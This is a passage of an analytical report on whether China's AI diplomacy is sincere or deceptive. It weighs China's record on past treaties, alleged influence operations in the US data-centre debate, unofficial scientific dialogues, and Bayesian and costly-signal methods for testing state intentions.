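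China appears to have meant its 1984 promise on Hong Kong and later dropped it. Its leaders at the time wanted Hong Kong's trade and investment, and Deng hoped to win over Taiwan with the same arrangement. Xi abandoned the promise in response to protests in 2020, 23 years after Deng died, so it is hard to argue that the leaders of 1984 were only biding their time. The case is still a reason to doubt China's word, because the Party broke a detailed treaty once it saw a threat to its authority.

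### Promises with a better record

China carried out a nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced that it would stop testing from the next day. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September but, like the United States, has not ratified it. China had carried out 45 tests by then and the United States more than 1,000, so stopping was a major sacrifice that froze an American lead in test data. Beijing now refuses to freeze an American lead in AI.

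In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out explosive nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The international organisation that monitors nuclear tests said one of its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, but they were too weak for it to determine the cause. The public evidence doesn't settle whether DiNanno is right. If he is, China has been lying about its conduct, but that would not show that its promise was false when made in 1996.

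How well China has kept its trade promises depends on how broadly one reads them. When it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it agreed to "eliminate all taxes and charges applied to exports" except on a list of products. It kept taxing rare earths and limiting their export, arguing that this protected the environment and conserved resources. After WTO judges ruled against it in 2014, it dropped the limits and taxes within a year. It was much slower to open its market to foreign payment-card companies. It lost a WTO case over this in 2012 and claimed to have complied, but Mastercard did not get permission to process domestic payments until 2023.

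American trade officials complain that when China loses a WTO case, it corrects the rule at issue but keeps the subsidies and favouritism behind it. The Chinese government says it has honoured its commitments, and both sides can cite real examples. A country that ignores a WTO ruling risks retaliation, so China's compliance shows that it responds to penalties but is weak evidence of its sincerity.

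China's promise on CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once common in insulating foam, was the easiest to measure. The Montreal Protocol required China to end production and use of the gas by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later researchers used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

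Chinese officials blamed illegal producers and said their inspectors had found only a few. They tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. The government probably wasn't practicing deception, since the gas was worth little to the state and the treaty did not affect its power. More likely, factories broke the law to save money and local officials missed or ignored this. The lesson for AI is that Chinese companies can break a promise that the leadership means, and that the leadership may act once foreigners can prove the violation.

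### The draft treaty on weapons in space

China's AI proposals mostly offer new rules, so they are more like the treaty on weapons in space that it proposed with Russia in 2008 and revised in 2014 than like any of its promises. The draft would have banned placing weapons in outer space and using or threatening force against other countries' space objects.

American diplomats objected that the treaty China and Russia proposed in 2008 to ban weapons in space contained no means of verification and left that to a possible later agreement. Its sponsors replied that checking objects in orbit was difficult and expensive, and that countries could agree on the rules before working out how to check them. Critics also objected that the ban suited its sponsors. It would have stopped the United States from putting missile defences in orbit, but countries could still have developed, tested and stockpiled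 ground-based missiles that destroy satellites. China had tested one in January 2007, a year before it proposed the treaty, and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

China's draft space treaty resembles its later position on autonomous weapons, which also offered a ban that would not have covered the weapons China was building. The draft is strong evidence that China writes arms-control proposals in its own interest, but not strong evidence of deception, because any diplomat could read it and see what was missing, as many did. The Strategist notes that even countries that wanted binding rules for space did not support the treaty.

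Chinese diplomats may also have sincerely wanted the ban. A country that fears American weapons in orbit has good reason to propose a treaty against them, and little reason to volunteer limits on its own missiles. Showing deception would require evidence that Beijing proposed the treaty only to look peaceful, while expecting it to fail or planning to put weapons in orbit itself.

### How far the record carries over

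These cases are not a fair sample, because they are the ones people argue about. Critics of China cite the Spratlys, and its defenders cite the nuclear moratorium. China has also signed thousands of agreements on matters such as air routes and postal services, and the ones it keeps get little coverage. But counting all of these would overstate how reliably China keeps difficult promises, since keeping a postal agreement requires almost no sacrifice.

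One way to reduce selection bias is to check everything that leaders promised on a single occasion. At his 2015 press conference with Xi, Obama also praised China's plan for a national carbon market, which was due to start in 2017 and opened in 2021. He mentioned his own pledge of $3 billion to a climate fund for poor countries, of which his government paid $1 billion before he left office. Both presidents welcomed the nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump abandoned in 2018. The United States also failed to do some of what its president said that day, but few people would take Trump's decision on Iran as evidence that Obama had lied.

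China's record is less reassuring under Xi Jinping, who has led the country throughout its calls for AI cooperation. Deng Xiaoping's government made the promise on Hong Kong, and Jiang Zemin was president when China stopped nuclear testing. Only the assurances on hacking and the Spratlys came from Xi, and both turned out badly.

Two cases can't establish how often Xi's assurances are insincere. Suppose an analyst starts with no opinion about the rate, treats each assurance as an independent draw, and counts both of these as insincere. He can be 90 per cent sure that the rate is between about 37 and 98 per cent. If he decides that Xi meant the hacking pledge, which is disputed, the range becomes 14 to 86 per cent. Both calculations assume that Xi's promises about AI are as likely to be insincere as his promises about reefs and hacking.

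China's conduct over Hong Kong and the Spratlys is in some respects a poor guide to how it would treat AI agreements. The Party regards both as Chinese territory and considers foreign objections there illegitimate. Rules on testing AI models do not raise the same sovereignty concerns, although rules on military AI might. Many of China's AI statements are also recommendations to everyone, so China could ignore them without strictly breaking a promise.

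The record is most useful for judging particular AI commitments. China has complied best where outsiders could measure the result or penalize a breach, as with CFC-11 and rare earths, and worst where the Party's authority or military position was at stake. The 5,000 training places that Xi promised developing countries are easy to count and threaten nothing the Party cares about, so the record gives little reason to doubt them. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 is much more like the Spratly remark, because it concerns the armed forces and depends on an undefined word, in this case "major".

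## United-front work and influence operations in the AI debate

A government can mislead foreigners without making them any promises, by working through people who do not appear to speak for it. In 2026 American politicians and industry groups accused China of doing this to turn Americans against AI data centres. They treated newspaper articles, anonymous social media accounts, American charities and two Chinese professors as parts of one campaign. Critics of the Chinese Communist Party often call such campaigns united-front work, a term the Party itself uses with a specific meaning.

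### What united-front work is

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines united-front work as efforts by Chinese Communist Party and government bodies to "coopt or coerce" groups outside the Party into meeting its demands and advancing China's interests. Lenin advised communists to form temporary alliances with friends and lesser enemies to defeat greater ones. Mao Zedong called this method a "magic weapon", a phrase Xi Jinping has also used. Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist in New Zealand, took it as the title of a 2017 study of China's political influence abroad. The commission's guide for Congress, *China's United Front Work* (2026), is taken from a 2023 report and draws on Brady and on Alex Joske, who has written a book about China's intelligence services.

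The Party describes the same work as an alliance. Its Regulations on United Front Work, revised in December 2020, cover twelve groups of people, including intellectuals outside the Party, religious figures, private business owners, students abroad, people in Taiwan and Chinese citizens living overseas. Foreigners are not among the named groups, but the last category covers anyone else the Party needs to "unite". The chapter on work overseas is mostly about Chinese people abroad, whom officials should encourage to love the motherland and accept Party rule. It ends with the broader task of creating a good international environment for China. The Global Taiwan Institute (2021), a Washington think tank, read the revision as expanding the Party's mission to influence foreigners.

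A leading group under the Politburo coordinates united-front work. Its office is in the Party's United Front Work Department, which also leads the work overseas. Many other bodies take part. According to the commission, the Party's International Liaison Department deals with more than 600 foreign political parties, and friendship associations promote the Party's interests while appearing to be non-governmental. The Ministry of State Security has recruited united-front figures abroad as secret agents and runs two front organisations that meet foreign scholars.

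The commission counts almost everything the Party does abroad as united-front work, including diplomats' meetings with foreign elites. By that standard, Chinese diplomats were doing united-front work when they persuaded Laos to join WAICO, so the label doesn't show whether they misled Laos. The table separates four activities that the 2026 accusations conflated.

| Activity | Who does it | What the audience can see | Example from the AI debate |
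|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Leaders and the foreign ministry | An official speaking for China | The Global AI Governance Initiative |
| State media | China Daily, Global Times, the broadcaster CGTN | The outlet's name, though not always its owner | Articles about American electricity bills |
| United-front work | Party bodies, through people outside the Party | The person, but often not the Party's part | Alleged of some American non-profits |
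| Covert operations | Contractors and security agencies | A false identity | Fake Americans posting about data centres |

These activities overlap, since a diplomat can cultivate a friendly businessman and a contractor can use fake accounts to spread a state newspaper's article. United-front work becomes deceptive when the Party hides its part in a relationship from people who would act differently if they knew. A community leader who presents the Chinese embassy's position as the view of local residents misleads his listeners, whereas a friendship association's open invitation to an American mayor to visit Shanghai involves little deception.

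### The Sanders event

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a national moratorium on new data centres a month earlier, held a discussion at the Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen had criticised the choice of speakers. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones.

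Most of the critics focused more on who the two men were than on what they said. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, published a transcript in its post *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng said that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement calling for a stop to it. Xue blamed the weakness of international efforts partly on geopolitics. He called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative", asked for "safe zones" where they could cooperate, and wanted them to help poorer countries get AI. He also admitted that China's regulation had "weaknesses and problems".

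Xue's remarks about the race and about poorer countries closely follow his government's line. The call to stop superintelligence goes further than the Global AI Governance Initiative, which does not ask anyone to stop, and a ban would also bind Chinese laboratories. This is evidence that the two men were giving their own views, but only modest evidence, because a ban could still help Beijing if only Americans obeyed it. In the remarks that Pekingnology transcribed, neither man mentioned data centres or American export controls.

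### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that promotes cryptocurrency, thought the event was "such an obvious psyop", or psychological operation. He told WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that it first made him look into the subject. On 18 May he published the institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), in which he blames the campaign against data centres on Chinese and Russian state media, a network of left-wing non-profits, and rich European donors.

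Lyman is right that Chinese state media have criticised American data centres. CGTN blamed them for rising energy prices in October 2025, and China Daily published a similar article in March 2026. Lyman contrasts these articles with China's subsidies for its own data centres, as Nathan Leamer had done. Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, counted roughly 46 Chinese state media articles that presented China's expansion of computing power as a success and America's as a failure. The coverage is slanted, but the outlets published it under their own names. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told WIRED that it was "totally normal" for English-language Chinese media to pick up stories from American news.

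Lyman's most serious evidence concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai who sold his company and gave most of his wealth to left-wing groups. In 2023 The New York Times reported that groups he funds coordinate with one another and closely follow Chinese government positions. Singham told the newspaper that he takes orders from no government. According to Lyman, one of these groups has criticised American chip policy since 2021. CodePink, an anti-war organisation that has received money from the network, has campaigned against data centres in Louisiana and Wyoming. If Party officials encouraged this, it would be united-front work in the commission's sense. But a self-described socialist like Singham might fund such campaigns without encouragement. Lyman also notes that American authorities have not charged any of the groups with acting as unregistered foreign agents.

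The European donations, which include a Swiss billionaire's gift to Greenpeace, are weak evidence of a Chinese campaign. Lyman writes that six foreign-linked charitable funds have given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion, much of it for climate and other causes. The main donors he names are Swiss and British. He connects one of them, the Oak Foundation, to China because it paid for work on reducing carbon emissions from the Belt and Road programme. He also cites a report of more than $39 million in foreign gifts, mostly from Switzerland, Britain and Denmark, to twelve groups opposing data centres.

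Lyman leaves open whether these people coordinate, but he thinks it significant that they all want the same outcome. The shared goal is less suspicious than it sounds, since people oppose data centres for different reasons. Environmentalists object to the energy they use, socialists to the companies that own them, and neighbours to the noise.

Lyman's account of the Sanders event is also unreliable. He writes that Xue used a Senate platform to repeat his view that export controls were counterproductive, but Pekingnology's transcript does not support this. The word "counterproductive" came from CGTN's summary of a February 2025 interview with Xue, fourteen months before the Sanders event, though Lyman says it was two months.

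The Bitcoin Policy Institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure. Lyman used to work for Riot Platforms, which builds such infrastructure, and was chief speechwriter to Bessent, who had criticised the Sanders event. He may still be right about Singham, where he relies on reporting by a newspaper with no stake in data centres.

### The letters to the government

Politicians soon repeated Lyman's accusations with fewer of his qualifications. In early June, three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI and the president's science advisers about a "coordinated effort" by foreign adversaries, particularly China, to slow American AI. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026) reports that their evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and from Power the Future, which campaigns against environmental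 groups. E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* describes that evidence as funding relationships, overlapping messages and what the investigators saw as ideological alignment.

On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party". Cotton (2026) cites only Lyman's report and the 2023 New York Times article. He counted the Sanders event as part of the campaign and objected that one panellist came from Tsinghua University, which he linked to Chinese military research. He also acknowledged that Americans have "valid concerns" about data centres.

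One accusation became stronger as others repeated it. In a May 2024 case about an Indian news site in Singham's network, Delhi police alleged that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster". Lyman first presents this correctly as a police accusation but later writes that payments had been "judicially identified" as Chinese. Cotton then told the Justice Department that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the network's paymaster. An official who read only Cotton's letter would think the evidence much stronger than it was. In Gooden (2026), a letter dated 21 July, House members asked the Justice Department again to investigate foreign-linked groups.

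### The fake accounts

On the day Cotton sent his letter, OpenAI published the best evidence of covert Chinese activity. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Their users wrote instructions in Chinese, and they connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its service in China.

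OpenAI called one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users asked for comic strips and short comments in English about rising electricity prices, some of them based on a genuine article in a regional newspaper. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the comics and comments next to links to real news. The users also pretended to be Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They uploaded work reports on how to build believable Facebook accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments.

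The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Trump but not Xi. One user described the accounts he ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI linked the group to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI could not establish which institution the group's users belonged to.

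Almost nobody noticed the China-linked campaign to influence the data center debate. OpenAI put it in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread, and found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that the campaign had not created the debate and was "trying to interfere in it", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

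OpenAI has an interest in the subject. It needs data centres, the campaign targeted it, and its report presents OpenAI's products as "democratic AI". OpenAI also chose which accounts to describe, and outsiders cannot see the records behind its conclusions. But the rest of the report is easier to believe because OpenAI found that the campaign failed, which does not help an industry that wants to blame China for its unpopularity.

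In August the social media company X said it had identified a much larger number of suspected Chinese accounts, about 200,000. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted on AI and energy policy. Axios' headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, gives a very different impression. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI business that depends on data centres.

Renée DiResta, who studied foreign influence campaigns at Stanford, points out that X did not say how many people saw the 200 accounts, whether data centres were their main subject or what the other 199,800 did. She writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that some of the accounts look like those OpenAI had already exposed, so the two announcements may partly describe the same people. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience.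 DiResta had seen the same thing in six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the 2022 American elections, where 84 per cent of about 706,000 tweets got no likes.

### Where the opposition came from

Some supporters of data centres say China is behind the opposition to them. Fortune (2026) reported that Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor developing a huge data centre in Utah, called China's role "an irrefutable fact". The groups he accused deny it. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign as thin and notes that many people promoting the theory have money in AI.

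Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had tracked opposition to data centres for a year on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that "domestic US actors" were leading the conversation. She had found two exceptions, neither of which is good evidence of a Chinese campaign: a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money.

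Masley writes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that he can always trace alarming claims about data centres to American sources, though he accepts that China has an interest in slowing their construction. Lyman accused Beijing of spreading fear and falsehoods, but also told the Washington Free Beacon, in *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, that China was magnifying anger "in what is otherwise an organic opposition movement".

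The polls fit a domestic explanation. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from a survey in February and March. Posts that almost nobody read cannot explain a change of that size. Higher bills and new building projects, which people can see for themselves, are more likely causes.

But these replies address only the claim that China caused the opposition. An attempt to deceive Americans is relevant to judging Chinese intentions even if it failed. OpenAI has fairly strong evidence that somebody in China, probably working for government clients, posed as Americans to turn Americans against their own country's industry.

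In 2022, fake accounts that researchers linked to China attacked the Australian company Lynas over its planned rare-earths plant in Texas, and then two other companies that wanted to produce the metals in North America. China dominates that market, so the campaigns suited its commercial interests. They make it more plausible that the people behind the data-centre posts also wanted to hold back a competitor.

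### From fake accounts to diplomatic proposals

The fake accounts alone do not establish whether China's AI diplomacy is deceptive. A provincial government may have paid for them without instructions from Beijing. Contractors also have commercial reasons to run such accounts, since they can report thousands of posts to a client who doesn't check whether anyone read them. If Beijing did order the campaign, it might have wanted only to embarrass the United States. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told WIRED that Chinese state media and connected accounts often amplify genuine American grievances for that purpose.

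The content of the posts gives little support to the idea that they were part of the same plan as Xi's proposals. OpenAI's examples from "Data Center Bandwagon" are about electricity prices. If officials had designed the accounts to help Chinese diplomats slow down American AI, at least some of the posts would probably have warned of runaway AI or called for a treaty with China. "Tech and Tariffs" is more similar to what Chinese diplomats say, because it complains that America wants to dominate technology and write the rules. But the diplomats say this openly, so the fake accounts amplified the message without concealing anything about China's position.

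The Global AI Governance Initiative recommends that nobody use AI to manipulate opinion or meddle in another country's affairs. In the data-centre campaign, the users of these accounts did both with ChatGPT. If officials in Beijing approved their work, the government broke its own recommendation and may never have intended to follow it. The campaign is not evidence of whether Chinese leaders want chips, favour common safety tests or fear losing control of AI.

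The accounts should still make people somewhat more suspicious of China's proposals. To use invented figures, a reader might think there is a 30 per cent chance that the proposals are deceptive before he hears about the accounts. He might also think the probability of such accounts appearing is 90 per cent if the proposals are deceptive and 60 per cent if they are sincere, because a sincere government might also run fake accounts. He should then raise his estimate to about 39 per cent. The change would be small for anyone who already expected Chinese contractors to run fake accounts, and larger for someone who had thought the Chinese government would never do this.

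Representative Kat Cammack's claim that China's leaders exploit Americans' fears about AI therefore has some support, if worries about electricity bills count as fears about AI and the clients of a provincial contractor count as China's leaders. This evidence does not show that Xi offers talks on AI safety in order to exploit those fears.

### Chinese scientists and unofficial dialogues

Chinese and American specialists also meet privately to discuss AI, without authority to negotiate for their governments. Diplomats call this Track II dialogue. If the Chinese participants are working for the Party, the Americans might come home wrongly believing that Chinese experts share their fears, and pass that belief on to officials in Washington.

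Xue Lan's case shows how hard it is to judge such people by their titles. Besides chairing a national committee on AI governance, he is a counsellor of the State Council, according to Lyman. A counsellor is an adviser, while a state councillor is a senior member of the cabinet. But in its united-front regulations, the Party describes counsellors' offices as having both a united-front and an advisory character. At least 70 per cent of counsellors must come from outside the Party, and the United Front Work Department helps to guide the offices. Lyman could have made a stronger case, because the Party itself counts Xue's post as part of the united front.

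The Party created these posts mainly to win over respected outsiders and get their advice. Officials may also use a counsellor from outside the Party to win over foreigners, but the post does not show that they do. It does suggest limits on what he will say. The regulations tell officials to track the political attitudes of prominent people outside the Party, especially on "major matters of principle", and Party members are subject to its discipline.

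An American who meets Xue or Zeng can therefore expect them to know what officials think and to avoid criticising the Party in public. At the Sanders event neither man criticised censorship or the Chinese army's use of AI. Their silence is poor evidence that they approve of either, and their praise for Chinese regulation doesn't show much about whether it works.

Official ties are a bad test of sincerity because nearly every prominent Chinese expert has them. Chan told WIRED that "almost by definition" a discussion needs people who matter in the Chinese debate, and in China those people advise the government. The regulations also require every university's Party committee to assign united-front work to an office, so almost any Chinese professor can be linked to the united front. Xue is also a nonresident fellow at Brookings, which few people would take as proof that he works for the US government.

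Lyman found that Zeng wrote in China Daily in November 2022 against "exclusive groups", a phrase the Chinese government used in the Global AI Governance Initiative eleven months later. Zeng also borrowed Xi's slogan about a shared future for mankind, and Global Times has published him several times since. But he also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he is probably both sincere about the danger and willing to support his government's diplomacy.

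The fairest complaint about the Sanders event is that incomplete disclosure could easily have led viewers to think Zeng and Xue were more independent than they were. Zeng told the audience that scientists needed to keep "a very independent role" and that all four speakers came from science and science policy. Xue mentioned a committee on which he and Zeng had worked but not, in the transcribed remarks, his post as a counsellor. Sanders introduced him only as coming from Tsinghua University. Xue's posts are public, and Sanders could have described them in a sentence, so this looks more like a careless introduction than a Chinese deception.

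A few institutions deserve more suspicion. The commission, citing Joske among others, identifies the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations as a front for the Ministry of State Security that engages foreign scholars to influence policy debates. An American who discusses AI with one of its researchers should assume that the ministry will hear about the conversation and may have shaped what the researcher says. The conversation may still be informative, since a researcher close to the security services may know more about official thinking than an independent professor.

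Treating every affiliation as proof would make such cases harder to notice, because a professor with an advisory post would look the same as a member of an intelligence front. American officials who dismissed everything Chinese scientists said as Party instructions would also miss it when one of them went beyond the official line, as Zeng did on superintelligence. Those officials would be left listening mostly to exiles, who can speak freely but usually have less access to Chinese policymakers.

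The suspicion also extends to Americans. Lyman and Cotton treated Sanders's panel as part of a foreign campaign, though Sanders had his own reasons for inviting people who shared his fear of AI. DiResta compares the talk of Chinese bots to how some people on the left blamed "Russian bots" for real disagreement after the 2016 election.

The two professors' statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence of their sincerity than their titles are. Xue's warning in Chinese state media about self-improving models applies to Chinese laboratories as much as to American ones.

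## How the claim of deception could be tested

Most of what Chinese leaders have said and done about AI is consistent with both deception and sincerity. A good test therefore needs an action that is more likely under one reading than the other, and predictions that analysts make before they know the result. If an analyst treats both warm and cold speeches by Xi as signs of deception, no speech could contradict the theory.

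Probability theory rules out treating everything China might do as evidence of deception. An analyst's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates he would hold after each possible event, weighted by how likely he thinks each event is. If a friendly act would raise his estimate that China is deceiving others, the absence of that act has to lower it. If he puts the chance of deception at 50 per cent today and knows he will put it at 70 per cent tomorrow whatever China does, his estimate should already be 70 per cent.

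### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of deception are the probability that China is deceptive divided by the probability that it is sincere, where "sincere" covers both the self-interest and the real-concern readings. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if China is deceptive ÷ probability of the evidence if China is sincere)

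The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds of deception, and Xi gives a friendly speech about AI. The analyst thinks a deceptive government would give such a speech 95 per cent of the time and a sincere one 90 per cent of the time. The ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so the probability of deception rises from 50 to about 51 per cent.

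Suppose China lets outside inspectors examine its most advanced models. The analyst thinks a deceptive government would do this 10 per cent of the time and a sincere one 40 per cent of the time. The ratio of these two figures is 0.25, so the probability of deception falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. If China refuses, the ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and the probability rises from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance because many sincere governments would refuse too.

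Dividing "sincere" governments into self-interested and worried ones shows which reading becomes more likely. The 40 per cent could be an average of 20 per cent for a self-interested government and 60 per cent for a worried one.

| Reading | Probability before | Chance of accepting inspectors | Probability after acceptance | Probability after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 50% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
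| Self-interest | 25% | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Real concern | 25% | 60% | 60% | 13% |

Acceptance would mainly support real concern, and refusal would barely change the probability of self-interest.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's guesses. If he thought a sincere Chinese government would accept inspectors only 15 per cent of the time, for fear of spies, acceptance would lower the probability of deception only to 40 per cent. Twenty friendly speeches would raise it to about 75 per cent if he treated each as independent evidence, but they aren't independent, because the same officials write them from the same guidelines.

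### Cheap talk

A speech requires almost no sacrifice from the speaker, and economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out when cheap talk can still inform a listener. In their model, one person knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who then acts. The two want somewhat different actions. The sender never conveys the exact truth but can convey a rough version of it if their interests are close enough.

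In their best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the sender can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing, because the sender would exaggerate whatever the truth was.

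A Chinese leader who wanted American companies to slow down more than the danger of AI justified would exaggerate that danger. The Americans would expect this, so they would learn little from his warning. The two governments' interests are much closer on avoiding a nuclear war that starts with a software fault, so Xi's statements on that subject are more credible.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk, but they think contact over a long period still provides some evidence, for instance if officials keep returning to the same goals.

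### Costly signals

The political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a government to back up its words. It can sink costs, which means spending something at once, or it can tie its hands by making a later retreat expensive. Either kind of signal separates sincere governments from deceivers only if two conditions hold:

1. Sending the signal costs a deceiver more than he would gain from the deception.
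2. Sending it costs a sincere government less than it would gain if others believed it.

To use invented figures again, suppose a deceptive government would gain 100 if Americans believed it, because they would slow down while it raced ahead. A sincere government would gain 40 from a safer world. A donation of 60 to a UN fund would not show sincerity, since only the deceptive government would gain more than it gave. The sincere government might lose 15 in commercial secrets to inspectors, while the deceptive one might lose 120 because they would find its hidden programme. In this example, only the sincere government would gain by accepting inspections, so accepting them would be a sign of sincerity.

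Patell and Guest prove a version of this point in their work on how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to destroy them. In their model, a state that is either restrained or aggressive sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack before the state becomes too strong. If the rival waits, the state gains its lead and decides whether to exploit it. The rival can never tell from money spent up front which kind of state it faces, because a restrained state would pay up to the cost of the war it avoids, while an aggressive one would pay up to that cost plus everything it expects to gain from domination.

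In their model, however, both kinds of state keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. That would protect the rival but reveal nothing about the state's motives. If China one day keeps a closely monitored agreement with heavy penalties, that will not show that its leaders never wanted to cheat. Commitments that a government accepts before it has to are the most useful evidence of its intentions.

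Patell and Guest also allow for a restrained state that turns aggressive later. In their model, its rival should hold back only if the chance of this is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the limit is 10 per cent. American planners have to consider such a change, but it doesn't affect whether a promise was deceptive when China made it.

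### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four kinds of costly signal for AI. Besides tied hands and sunk costs, they include installment costs, which a government bears over many years, and reducible costs, which it bears up front but can recover later through its conduct. The table applies all four to actions China could take.

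| Kind of cost | Something China could do | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Publish a rule on which weapons need a person's approval for each strike | Low, unless outsiders could detect a breach |
| Sunk cost | Give CnAISDA its own laboratory and several hundred testers | Moderate for real concern, low for deception |
| Installment cost | Let foreign inspectors audit chips in its largest data centres every year | High, because audits cost a cheat far more |
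| Reducible cost | Keep advanced chips in a neutral country and lose them if it breaks an agreement | High, if the chips are worth more than cheating |

Public promises constrain leaders when somebody can punish them for breaking their word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Chinese voters can't remove Xi, so the punishment would have to come from foreign governments. The testing laboratory is also a poor test of deception, because a hundred million dollars a year is so little for the Chinese state that a deceiver would be willing to spend it. Funding the laboratory would still be some evidence of real concern, since the testers would probably find problems that a government with only commercial motives would prefer not to know about.

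Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep chips abroad. The owner would use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. If China did the same, it would need to leave enough chips there that losing them would outweigh whatever it hoped to gain by cheating, which is hard to estimate in advance.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. For example, if Moonshot delays a model for fear of lawsuits, the delay costs it money but is not evidence of Xi's intentions.

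### Five tests

The table sets out five tests and what each reading predicts.

| Evidence | Deception | Self-interest | Real concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched texts | Domestic instructions contradict promises to foreigners | The same promises, with more about rivalry at home | Domestic rules at least as strict as the promises |
| China's relative position | Support for limits ends once China no longer needs rivals to slow down | Requests follow China's needs, and China states them openly | Warnings follow accidents and new dangers, whoever is ahead |
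| WAICO | Secret instructions contradict assurances to members | An open preference for Chinese products and standards | Staff and money go to safety tests, including tests of Chinese models |
| Incident channel | China asks about American accidents and hides its own | China reports accidents that threaten it or will come out anyway | China reports embarrassing accidents early |
| Verified limits | China accepts limits that nobody can check and refuses the others | China accepts checks in return for chips or markets | China accepts checks even without such a return |

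#### Matched texts

Earlier studies of Chinese texts compared China with the United States or counted slogans, so none of them directly tested whether Chinese officials say different things to foreign and Chinese audiences. A better study would pair each Chinese statement to foreigners with one that the same body made to Chinese readers on the same subject within about three months. After publishing their coding rules, two people who did not know the intended audience would record which danger each passage names, who has to act and whether the action is compulsory. They would do the same for a subject on which nobody suspects deception, such as earthquake relief, to find out how much Chinese officials normally vary their language.

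According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Xi had made a promise on military AI. Xinhua's account does not mention the promise, which makes it a good test case. If Xi made it and meant to keep it, Chinese officers need to know about it, so researchers could spend the next year looking for it in the army's newspaper and in journals for officers.

Finding nothing could mean that Bessent overstated what Xi said, that Xi doesn't expect the army to change, or that the army sent out the order in secret. This ambiguity is the test's main weakness. The test also can't detect a deception that only a few people need to know about.

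#### China's relative position

Researchers could count each month how often Chinese officials call for limits on the most advanced AI and for open access to technology. They could then compare these counts with the gap between the best Chinese and American models and with the number of serious AI accidents. But since 2023 the gap has narrowed while AI has become more dangerous, so almost any change in China's language fits several explanations.

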